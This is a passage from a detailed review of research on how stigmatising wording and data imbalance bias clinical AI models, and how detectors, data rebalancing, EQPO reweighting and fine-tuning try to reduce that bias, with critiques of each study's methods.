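Huang and colleagues began with neutral notes about four patients. One had sickle cell disease and severe pain, one had obesity and a painful knee, one had cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and swollen legs, and one had widespread pain and suspected fibromyalgia. They replaced neutral phrases with 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 loaded ones but did not change vital signs or laboratory results. They also varied personal details such as name, age, sex and race to make 128 versions of every note.

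Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose one of four treatments for each version. The least intensive option scored 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100. For the man with sickle cell disease, the options ranged from an injection of the non-opioid ketorolac to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone. Each model answered 1,920 prompts per case.

All nine models favoured less intensive treatment when the notes contained loaded language. A single loaded sentence produced a statistically significant change, and treatment scores fell further as more were added. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the scores most. The effect was largest in the fibromyalgia case, where laboratory tests and scans were normal and the models had little evidence besides the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted most and GLM-5 least.

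The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, sex or race did, although changing 21 phrases alters a note much more than changing a name does. The result fits the pain audit, in which Young and Matthews found almost no effect of race or sex.

The 128 versions of each note are close copies, so the experiment is based on only four stories, and significance tests that count every copy separately will overstate the certainty of the results. The agreement between nine models and the steady worsening with each dose are better evidence. Another limitation is that the score measures how much treatment a model recommends, and more treatment isn't always better. A doctor might reasonably hesitate before ordering both a scan and a surgical referral for a sore knee.

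Huang and colleagues also had the models complete a questionnaire for clinicians, with items on how much they respect the patient and whether he is likely to exaggerate. Scores were lower with the loaded notes in every model and every case. The researchers interpret this as damage to the model's underlying representation of the patient, but a questionnaire can't establish that. Some drop was also inevitable, because one item covers how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and the loaded notes describe him as noncompliant.

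### Why rewriting did worse than reasoning

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shifted most for each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia. The first, which they call chain-of-thought, raised the model's built-in reasoning to high or maximum, from off or minimum in the main experiment.

In the second remedy, the model rewrote the note and then based its decision on the new version. The rewriting prompt contained definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and instructions to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing.

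More reasoning reduced the shift but did not remove it. The benefit shrank as the number of loaded phrases grew, and in the cirrhosis case it almost disappeared at the highest numbers. Rewriting helped less than reasoning, and neither improved the questionnaire scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatising language but are still swayed by it. That is possible, but they inferred it from the weak result and did not separately test whether models recognise such language.

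Their own sickle cell notes suggest another explanation. In the neutral note, the man had difficulty getting to an appointment because he now has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The loaded note also mentions the journey, but says of the appointment only that he "no-showed". A careful rewriter can change this to "missed his appointment" but can't say why he missed it, because the prompt forbids additions. He also "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed in one version and "frequently overuses" it in the other, which is a difference of fact as well as tone. The researchers say they altered only the framing, but several substitutions removed an explanation or changed how often something happened, so even a perfect rewrite would leave the man looking less reliable than the neutral note does.

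The comparison may also have favoured reasoning. The study's standard setting was to turn reasoning off or keep it at its minimum, and the models probably used that setting when they made decisions from the rewritten notes.

In a better test, clinicians would neutralise each loaded note using only the facts it contains. If the models then recommended as much treatment as they do from the original neutral note, the problem would be the models' rewriting. If they still recommended less, the problem would be the facts missing from the loaded note.

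### How well software recognises the wording

Some separate evidence about recognition comes from a study of detectors, *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 55 words that can convey approval or disapproval, such as "pleasant", "angry" and "noncompliant". They used software to extract short passages containing these words from notes about births at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. Three clinicians labelled 1,015 passages as stigmatising, privileging (approving of the patient) or neutral. The researchers trained detectors on 60% of the passages, used 20% to adjust the settings and kept 20% for testing.

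Only 19% of the passages were stigmatising, so a simple word search would mostly raise false alarms. For example, "difficult" is neutral when it describes the extraction of a baby but critical in "difficult historian", which means a patient who gives a poor account of their illness.

To score the detectors, Landi and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of success:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

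For the stigmatising label, $P$ is the share of flagged passages that are stigmatising, and $R$ is the share of stigmatising passages that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the average over the three labels for the New York notes and 275 passages from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital.

| Detector | New York births | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
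| The same, with the key word pointed out | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| The same, with improved instructions and examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |

GatorTron, a model trained on clinical text, has about 1/200 as many weights as the largest Llama, so a hospital could run it cheaply. Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting on the New York notes. On the Boston notes, the fine-tuned Llama did worse than the prompted one, and GatorTron's small lead was within the range of uncertainty. The advice in the paper's title therefore holds only for a service that can label its own notes and train on them.

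Landi and colleagues describe GatorTron's decline as a 44% drop, but a fall from 0.96 to 0.66 is 31%. They attribute it mainly to differences between medical specialties, though the sampling probably contributed too. The Boston set contained five passages for each of the 55 words, and 13 of those words never appeared in the New York notes used for training, so nearly a quarter of the Boston passages tested the detector on a word absent from its training data. When the researchers trained on the Boston notes instead, the best detector scored 0.80 on Boston notes and 0.71 on New York notes. Training on a mixture of specialties seems to produce a detector that is more accurate on notes from elsewhere but less accurate on notes from the same source as its training data.

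When stigmatising notes are rare, a larger share of a detector's alerts can be false. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to find judgemental wording about addiction in intensive care notes. On notes from a different health system, it scored 0.978 when half the notes were stigmatising. In the full collection of 288,130 notes, only 0.72% were stigmatising, and the score fell to 0.759. If the detector still caught nearly all of them, that score implies that about two in three of its alerts were false. Some of those alerts would be correct, because the human labelling had missed some stigmatising wording. When an addiction specialist reviewed 93 apparent false alarms from the original test, she agreed with the model on 10.

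The performance of small models without fine-tuning depends heavily on how the prompt is written. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B caught 15% of the stigmatising notes when given a one-sentence instruction. With six labelled examples in the prompt, it caught 94% but also wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral notes, including plain descriptions of fractures and complications.

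These results partly support Huang and colleagues' explanation. A model can overlook judgemental wording until someone points to the word or supplies examples, and the rewriting prompt gave definitions without examples. But the detector studies used older and mostly much smaller models than the nine in the treatment experiment. Some evidence also suggests that models can avoid such wording when told to. According to Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), researchers who tested 107 models found that targeted prompts cut stigmatising terms in the models' own reasoning by up to 92%. This doesn't prove that the models' decisions became fairer. Poor recognition of judgemental wording and missing facts probably both weakened the rewriting.

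Detectors that begin with a word list also miss prejudice expressed without any insulting word. In the loaded sickle cell note, the patient's girlfriend is "lying on the bed with shoes on", a detail that invites contempt. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* acknowledges this limit for its own data, which consisted of sentences chosen by keyword. Such a detector would also miss the euphemisms that Rickman found in summaries about women, because they sound kind.

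### Labels that moved sicker patients down the queue

Most studies of wording can't show whether a changed decision is a worse one. In a paper for *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas judged decisions against what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the team used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritise, and with neutral clinical information all three picked the right one at rates well above chance.

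The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would get worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department turned every model away from the sicker patient at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the worst result for any combination of model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

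The team also compared neutral and stigmatising phrasings. Alexander reports that the stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. He describes the two versions as the same idea in different words, but the published examples don't support this. One pair contrasts an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". The second phrase is a non-judgemental count that the first omits. Another pair contrasts opioid use disorder "on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These patients are in different states of health, and the second faces a more immediate risk of overdose. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore reflect a change in the facts rather than the wording.

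The design is also limited because, as Alexander describes it, the label always went on the patient who was going to deteriorate, so any loss of priority counted as harm. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate on a given visit, a model that lowers their priority could be right on average, but this test would count only the cases where it was wrong. Adding the same labels to the other patient in each pair would show whether the labels make the model less accurate overall. Either way, giving lower priority to a frequent visitor who is having a heart attack would harm that person.

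### What deleting the labels would lose

The simplest response is to remove the frequent-visitor label and the psychiatric history before giving the record to the model. This may be reasonable for a first decision about urgency, since the three models did well with neutral clinical information alone. But Jarrett and colleagues added details to records as an experiment, so their result doesn't show how much a patient's true history would help.

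For other decisions, the loss could be serious. If Mrs Hall has called an ambulance 17 times this year, that number may be the best evidence in her file that she can't cope at home. A triage model might lower her priority because of it, but a social worker deciding on her care hours needs to see it. A psychiatric history may include past suicide attempts, or drugs that interact badly with a new prescription. The man in the sickle cell case takes 100 mg of OxyContin twice a day. Without that fact, a doctor couldn't know that he is used to opioids and that an ordinary dose may do little for his pain.

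Replacing a label can also change the meaning of a record. The most common terms in Sethi and colleagues' stigmatising notes were "etoh abuse" (etoh is shorthand for alcohol) and "alcohol abuse", followed by "alcoholic cirrhosis", a long-established name for a disease. Automatically changing "alcohol abuse" to the kinder-sounding "alcohol use disorder" could add a formal diagnosis to the record when the original writer may have meant only that the patient drank too much.

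It is usually safer to replace prejudiced wording with more specific facts, such as how many visits and what for, which drug and when, or which appointment the person missed and why. Only someone who knows the patient can supply these facts, so a detector is probably more useful while staff are writing the note than years later, when a model summarises the file. An alert on the word "refused" could prompt Mrs Hall's social worker to add that the carers came at four in the afternoon to put her to bed. Sethi and colleagues also want detection to make clinicians more aware of their wording, but they tested only whether the software finds prejudiced wording. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts if too many were false alarms.

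## Does rebalancing the training data help?

Rebalancing can narrow one gap between groups while widening another. The most detailed evidence comes from models that analyze medical images, and there is much less from written records. In one study of children's clinical notes, about half the examples came from girls, but the model missed anxiety more often in girls than in boys.

### Three ways to change the balance

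Suppose Mrs Hall's council wants to train a model to recommend home visits, using 1,000 past assessments, 900 of White residents and 100 of Black residents. The training algorithm measures the model's error on each record and adjusts the model to lower the total error. Errors on White residents make up most of that total, so it falls most when the model gets their cases right.

*A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* explains that developers can resample by removing data from the larger group or adding data to the smaller one. The council could discard 800 of the White residents' records, but this would waste most of its data. It could instead use each Black resident's record nine times, but the model would still learn about only 100 Black people and might memorise their details. It could also have another model invent extra records.

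Counterfactual data augmentation adds an altered copy of each record to the training data. Software swaps the words that reveal the person's group, such as "Mrs" and "she", and keeps the recorded decision. *FairFlow* (2024) describes the aim as evening out how often such words appear alongside words that should be unrelated to the group. For example, if a council adds a swapped copy of every record, records with "Mrs" and records with "Mr" show a home visit equally often, so the title alone no longer helps the model predict the decision.

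Reweighting keeps the records as they are and changes how much each error counts:

$$L = \sum_i m_{g(i)}\,\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on record $i$, $m_{g(i)}$ is a multiplier for that person's group, and $L$ is the total that training is meant to lower. With a multiplier of 9 for Black residents and 1 for White residents, the two groups count equally. On average, this has the same effect as using each Black resident's record nine times. A multiplier has the advantage that it can change during training, for example by rising for a group when the model performs worse on it.

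### Errors that survive rebalancing

These methods work best when the recorded decisions are right and the problem is too few examples or a false association. They can't correct wrong labels (wrong answers in the training data). Aljohani cites a well-known case, uncovered by Obermeyer and colleagues, of an American care-management algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as lower risk. Adding more Black patients with the same labels would have reinforced the error.

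Counterfactual copies remove part of this kind of error. Suppose the council has given women 8 hours of care a week and men with the same needs 12. The copies attach 8 hours to some men and 12 to some women, so a model trained on equal numbers of 8-hour and 12-hour cases would learn to recommend about 10 hours for both sexes. It would treat them alike, but if 12 hours was right, it would recommend too little care for everyone.

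Copying also preserves gaps in the record, such as Mrs Hall's missing referral to the pain clinic. Swapping words can create new problems, because some symptoms are more common in one sex. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* that swapping may produce unrealistic combinations of symptoms.

A model's associations may not match the frequencies in its training notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, an older model, with 98 sentence templates from clinical notes, varying the patient's race and gender. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in the hospital notes used to train the model. The paper attributes this to amplification inside the model. Another possible source is the general text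 that the model learned from before it was trained on the hospital notes. In either case, balancing the hospital notes alone might leave much of the bias in place.

### How EQPO gives small groups more influence

*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025), first posted in October, describes a more sophisticated form of reweighting called Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization. It is a type of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, is rewarded for good ones and becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

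EQPO alters an existing method called GRPO. The model receives a case, such as a chest X-ray with a question about it, and writes ten answers. Each correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. GRPO then scores every answer against the other nine:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average of the ten rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If three of the ten answers are correct, they score about 1.5 each and the seven wrong ones score about −0.7. Training makes the model more likely to repeat answers with positive scores and less likely to repeat the others. GRPO takes no account of who the patient is, so a group with 100 times as many cases has roughly 100 times as much influence.

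EQPO divides each score by a factor that depends on the patient's group:

$$T_g = \sqrt{N_g} \times \bar{r}_g$$

$N_g$ is the number of cases from group $g$ in the current batch, and $\bar{r}_g$ is the model's average reward on them. The factor is small when the group is small or the model does badly on it, and dividing by a small factor makes the score larger. EQPO calculates a similar factor for each dataset, so that a large collection of X-rays doesn't outweigh a small collection of ultrasound scans. Finally, it rescales all the scores in the batch to keep the size of the training step steady.

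Suppose one group has 100 times as many cases as another, and the model does equally well on both. Under GRPO, the smaller group supplies 1/(1 + 100) of the training signal, or about 1%. Under EQPO, its share is √1/(√1 + √100) = 1/11, or about 9%. These shares come from the formula, and the researchers did not measure them in a training run. Dividing by the group's full size instead of its square root would raise the share to 50%. When Dai and colleagues tried that, training became unstable, and the average F1 score fell from 0.302 to 0.272.

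Many medical datasets don't record age or sex, so EQPO groups their cases by the model's own results instead. Each case has a list of ten rewards, one for each of the model's answers, and a clustering algorithm groups cases with similar lists. These clusters replace the age and sex groups in the formula. Dai and colleagues expect this to help because the cases a model performs poorly on often come from the groups least represented in its training data. But the ten answers have no meaningful order, so the lists show little more than how many answers were right.

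EQPO can't help with the hardest cases, where all ten answers are wrong. Each answer's reward then equals the average, so its score is zero and stays zero whatever factor EQPO divides it by. Dai and colleagues name these zero scores as one reason GRPO neglects difficult cases from small groups.

### What EQPO and resampling did to the gaps

Dai and colleagues trained three models, which read both images and text, on seven public datasets with about 280,000 images in total. Four of the datasets cover chest X-rays, head CT scans, mammograms and lung ultrasound, and the other three contain skin images. The table shows the results for one model, QoQ-Med3-8B, with patients grouped by age and sex.

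| Measure | GRPO | GRPO with resampling | EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of F1 scores across groups | 0.0467 | 0.0406 | 0.0262 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 10.38 | 6.77 | 5.49 |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.63 | 32.15 | 22.66 |
| Accuracy | 76.62% | 77.45% | 78.66% |
| Average F1 score | 0.301 | 0.277 | 0.302 |

The equal opportunity difference is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of real cases the model detects in its best and worst groups. The predictive parity gap compares the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong across groups. Resampling made detection more equal but nearly doubled the predictive parity gap, so a positive diagnosis became much less trustworthy for some patients than for others. Resampling would have looked successful in a study that reported only detection.

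EQPO reduced the spread of F1 scores by 43.9% and raised accuracy by two percentage points, but it widened the predictive parity gap from 16.63 to 22.66 relative to plain GRPO. This last result is missing from the abstract, which instead gives the predictive parity result for MedGemma-4B, where EQPO narrowed the gap.

The benefit varied between models. The spread of F1 scores fell by 51% on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B but by only 8% on MedGemma-4B. When the researchers hid age and sex labels, EQPO still reduced the spread by 24% on QoQ-Med3-8B. On MedGemma-4B, also without these labels, it raised the average F1 score by 12.5%, which the abstract highlights, but increased the spread by 31%. The clusters matched the hidden age and sex groups only weakly, scoring 0.109 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. EQPO without labels therefore seems to help with hard cases in general, whether or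 not they come from disadvantaged groups.

On MedGemma-4B, EQPO improved the F1 score for 25 of 33 combinations of dataset and patient group, but some groups did worse. In one collection of skin images, the score for people aged 26 to 50 fell from 0.262 to 0.186, although Dai and colleagues say that younger patients lost little if anything. On mammograms, the score for the oldest women fell from 0.238 to 0.205.

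The results are averages of four runs, reported without uncertainty ranges, and some of the test sets are small. The X-ray test used 225 images and the ultrasound test 96 recordings, which leaves few people in each age group. The low F1 scores are another reason for caution, because they show that the models were still poor at finding the diseases. A model can reach about 79% accuracy mostly by predicting that a rare disease is absent.

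Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated EQPO on health records. Applying it to care summaries would also require a different reward, because a summary has no single correct answer. In a short trial, they had another model grade the reasoning and added this grade to the reward, but that trial also used medical images.

### Equal numbers of girls and boys

There is little evidence on whether rebalancing the training data reduces bias in current language models used in care. None of the text studies below retrained a model on rebalanced care records and then compared its summaries of women and men. Most used small models that sort text into categories.

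Ive and colleagues studied notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. They trained Clinical-BigBird, an older model for long clinical texts, to predict which children would later receive a diagnosis of anxiety. They built five versions, for children aged 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. They matched every child with anxiety to one of the same age and sex without it, so half the children of each sex had anxiety. Girls made up 49% of the examples on average.

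Even so, the models missed anxiety in girls about 9 percentage points more often than in boys. The gap was 13 points at age 15, even though girls made up 69% of the examples at that age, so a shortage of girls can't explain it. The boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology, so the models had different information about the two sexes.

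Ive and colleagues then changed the training notes. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones slightly widened the gap. Removing the least informative fifth of sentences narrowed it by 27% on average, but the effect varied by age. At age 5 the gap almost disappeared because the model missed more boys (34%, up from 24%), while its result for girls barely changed. At age 10 the gap grew from 8 points to 14. All these models were also weak, with about 61% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

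### Depression interviews

Two teams used the same collection of recorded interviews between a virtual interviewer and people with and without depression. Fewer than 200 people were interviewed, so balancing the data has significant drawbacks.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used the transcripts of 186 people, whom they divided into four groups by sex and depression. They reduced each group to 19 people, leaving 76 in total. They couldn't do the same by race because only three Hispanic participants had depression. The paper doesn't compare results with and without balancing, so it doesn't show whether balancing helped.

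They also tested two training rules on Mental-RoBERTa, a small model for mental health text. One counts only the errors of whichever group the model is doing worst on. When groups were defined by race, this rule raised the share of depressed Hispanic participants that the model detected from zero to 88%, though this result is based on three people. The share of depressed White participants detected fell from 71% to 63%.

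The other rule adds a penalty for the largest difference in error between any two groups. It made detection rates almost equal, at 98% to 100% for Black, Hispanic and White participants, but only because the model labelled nearly everyone depressed. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 84% of the White participants who did not have depression.

A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, did about as well without rebalancing. With one example interview in its prompt, it detected depression in 74% of the men and 81% of the women who had it. Mental-RoBERTa's rates were 39% for men and 53% for women before the special training rules, and 73% and 82% with the first rule. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy still differed by race, and adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably change that.

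*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the sound recordings. One of its models predicted depression 2.6 times as often for women as for men, although the actual rates in the test set were almost equal. Cutting every group to 19 people brought the ratio to 0.96, but the F1 score fell from 0.626 to 0.593. Adding artificial examples made by blending the features of similar people raised the F1 score slightly, but it widened the difference in accuracy between the sexes from 2.9 percentage points to 5.6. The test set had only 47 people, so the drop in accuracy after the cut, from 68.1% to 66.0%, amounts to one more wrong prediction.

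### Predicting who gets housing

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied a task closer to social care. They used the records of 471 homeless people to predict the best housing each would reach, from remaining on the street to a permanent supported home. Men outnumbered women about four to one. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights raised its accuracy from 23% to 70%, but also increased the largest difference between one group's detection rate and the overall rate from 11 percentage points to 21.

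Lee and colleagues suspect that the shortage of women caused the wider gap. That is plausible, but the original model did no better than guessing among the four possible outcomes, which left little room for a gap. *FairLLaVA* (2026) gives an example from X-ray reports, where Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps by race and age, but its overall score was less than half that of the paper's own model.

Lee and colleagues added artificial records of women until the data had about 70% as many women as men, but neither accuracy nor fairness consistently improved. Giving the model a summary of the outreach workers' notes worked better, reducing the largest gap from 21 points to 10 while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. But the test set had only about 71 people, including perhaps 14 women, so one woman's result could change the women's rate by 7 points or more.

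The outcome is also a poor guide to what people need because, as the researchers point out, discrimination by landlords can affect who gets a home. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men, or of Black and White clients, would still learn to predict which people landlords accepted.

### Filling the gaps with invented records

Synthetic text can help when a model has seen too few examples of something. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, trained models to find social factors, such as housing problems, in the notes of radiotherapy patients. Only 3% of the sentences in the training data mentioned any of these factors, and 20 sentences mentioned housing. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 1,800 more examples. For one mid-sized model, Flan-T5 Large, the F1 score for housing rose from 0 to 0.67.

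Adding the synthetic sentences made an older BERT model worse and did not help the best models on notes from another hospital. The sentences balanced kinds of need rather than groups of people. When the researchers added a patient's race or gender, the fine-tuned models changed their answers for 14.3% of sentences, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show that synthetic data reduced bias.

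Researchers disagree about how far such gains extend. *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* (Gabriel, Litake and colleagues, 2024) also used GPT-written notes to train models to detect social needs, and found the approach promising. Wang's *Large language models for identifying social determinants of health* (2025) objected that the conclusion might not generalise, partly because some of the models may have been poorly trained. Gabriel's *Reply to Wang* (2025) accepted that simply prompting a large model might now work better, but noted that many such models were trained on few real health records.

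Work aimed directly at fairness mostly produces tables of data instead of written notes. *FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) reports that synthetic health data cut bias linked to a sensitive attribute by 70% compared with real data. *FairTabGen* (2025) reports fairness gains from less than 1% of the source data. These findings provide little evidence about summaries, because a table of ages and test results doesn't contain the wording that can make a care record misleading.

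Two studies come closer to testing counterfactual copies of clinical notes. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) added opposite-gender versions of people's biographies to a job classifier's training data to make it rely less on gender, and its accuracy did not fall. *FairEnc* (2026) used a language model to write a neutral version of each patient's notes and another with randomly chosen personal details. An even mix of the two gave the best balance of fairness and performance, but the model detects glaucoma from eye images as well as notes.

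Rephrasing clinical notes without changing which patients they describe does not appear to make models fairer. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), models trained on rephrased notes were no fairer at predicting death or readmission than models trained on the originals. They were also worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, which suggests that the rephrasing lost some clinical detail.

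Synthetic patient records can introduce new bias. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, which examined synthetic records from seven open models, warns that biased records could pass inequities on to medical education and patient care. GPT-4's invented heart patients included too many men, so adding them to a dataset would have made it less balanced. Specifying the group in advance may help. *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025) found that generating records one demographic group at a time matched real data more closely than a simpler approach. But a close match also reproduces any unequal care in the real records, so a council would need to check invented records of women like Mrs Hall against evidence of what those women need, as well as against its own files.

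## Does fine-tuning a model, or editing its internal activity, reduce bias?

Fine-tuning has reduced bias in several tests of small models. In the clearest clinical example, it made a triage model much less sensitive to a child's housing and language. Fine-tuning can also close one gap while widening another. Editing a model's internal activity has worked best on simple tasks. But when researchers switched off a model's internal signals for race, its judgements about real hospital notes hardly changed.

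### Learning from good answers, or from better and worse ones

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. Mrs Hall's council might fine-tune a model on care records paired with summaries by experienced social workers. The model would learn to imitate those summaries, including any bias in them.

Preference optimisation trains a model on two answers to each prompt, one marked as better. For Mrs Hall's record, the better summary might list both falls, while the worse one includes only the phrase "manages well at home". Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, so the model also learns what to avoid. EQPO makes a similar comparison among ten answers at once.

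A version of preference optimisation called SimPO adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write answer $y$, and dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the worse one's, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

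Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, and both answers start with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. The bracket then equals −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the better answer's average to −0.9 and lowers the worse one's to −1.9, the bracket equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction, $\Delta W = AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are two narrow grids of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 16.8 million entries. If $A$ and $B$ are each 16 numbers across on their narrow side, they have about 131,000 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

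### Imitating a teacher that doesn't know who the patient is

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used SimPO and LoRA to make medical models less sensitive to sex and race. SimPO trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Poulain et al. automated the marking because having experts judge thousands of answers would have been slow.

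The researchers started with about 1,500 medical questions from a collection designed to provoke biased answers. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answered each question without receiving any information about the patient's identity. Gemini also rewrote each question to include a sex, race or ethnicity picked at random from a list. The student model answered the rewritten question twice, and software marked the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as better. Because the teacher's answer can't depend on an identity it never received, the student learns to answer as if it hadn't received one either. The method only makes sense where identity should be irrelevant, and the researchers warn against using it for questions about topics such as pregnancy.

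The student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two medical models, Meditron 7B and OpenBioLLM 8B. Before training, the medical models generally showed the most bias. OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on six of ten questions, and by 35 points in the worst case.

After training, the largest gap between groups shrank on average for all four models in tests of pain relief, specialist referral and scans. In a third set of cases, the models rated statements about patients on a five-point scale, and differences that were statistically significant before training were no longer significant afterwards. Accuracy on 500 questions about medical research showed no major drop.

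The method doesn't check which of the two answers is fairer. Both might be fair, or both biased, and the one closer to Gemini's may just be better written. The students might have improved by copying a stronger model. To test this, Poulain and colleagues had each model act as its own teacher. Bias still fell, though slightly less, so copying probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Training on any consistent set of answers might still have had a similar effect. They could have tested this by running the same procedure with no identities in the questions.

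Their main measure is the gap between groups, so it can't show whether the models became more equal by giving pain relief more often or by refusing it more often. The accuracy check doesn't settle this, because it used questions about published research instead of decisions about patients.

Later work has tried other forms of training. Aljohani cites EquityGuard, a 2025 system that matches patients to clinical trials and answers medical questions. It uses contrastive learning, which teaches a model which inputs to treat alike.

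### A triage model that became steadier

Fine-tuning can reduce bias even when it is meant only to make a model better at its task. Aljohani fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 descriptions of children's emergency visits, each with a nurse's urgency rating. To test for bias, Aljohani added one detail at a time, such as the family's insurance or housing, to 352 cases. An added detail changed the original model's rating 16.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 5.3% of the time. Both models gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so the added text caused these changes, rather than random variation between runs.

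Those percentages include reactions to harmless additions, such as a note that the family speaks English, so they measure both bias and how easily any extra text sways the model. The table uses the published breakdown to compare groups more directly. It shows the percentage of cases that became less urgent minus the percentage that became more urgent, so a positive number means the detail tended to lower a child's priority.

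| Added detail | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | +9.4 | +2.9 |
| Needs an interpreter | −8.2 | +2.0 |
| Stable housing | +17.6 | +2.3 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | −13.1 | −1.4 |
| White | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Black | +2.0 | +0.9 |

Fine-tuning cut the gap between children with stable and unstable housing from about 31 points to 4, and the language gap from about 18 points to 1. The gap between Black and White children was already almost zero, so for race the model only became steadier. Both versions were prompted to ignore all these details, so fine-tuning removed sensitivity that the instruction had not.

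A model's ratings can also become steady because it ignores all new information. To check for this, Aljohani added facts that should raise a child's priority. When the added fact was a seizure, the fine-tuned model gave a more urgent rating in every case, while the original model did so in 86% of cases. For severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%.

After fine-tuning, saying that the child arrived during a busy night or weekend still lowered the model's urgency rating in 10.5% of cases, although crowding doesn't change how ill a child is. The model may also have learned the nurses' own biases, and this test would miss any that depend on what the clinical notes say. Results were similar on 245 cases from a triage handbook, but these may not be an independent check, because the training data also included 245 handbook-style cases and the paper doesn't say whether they are the same ones.

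### One gap narrows and another widens

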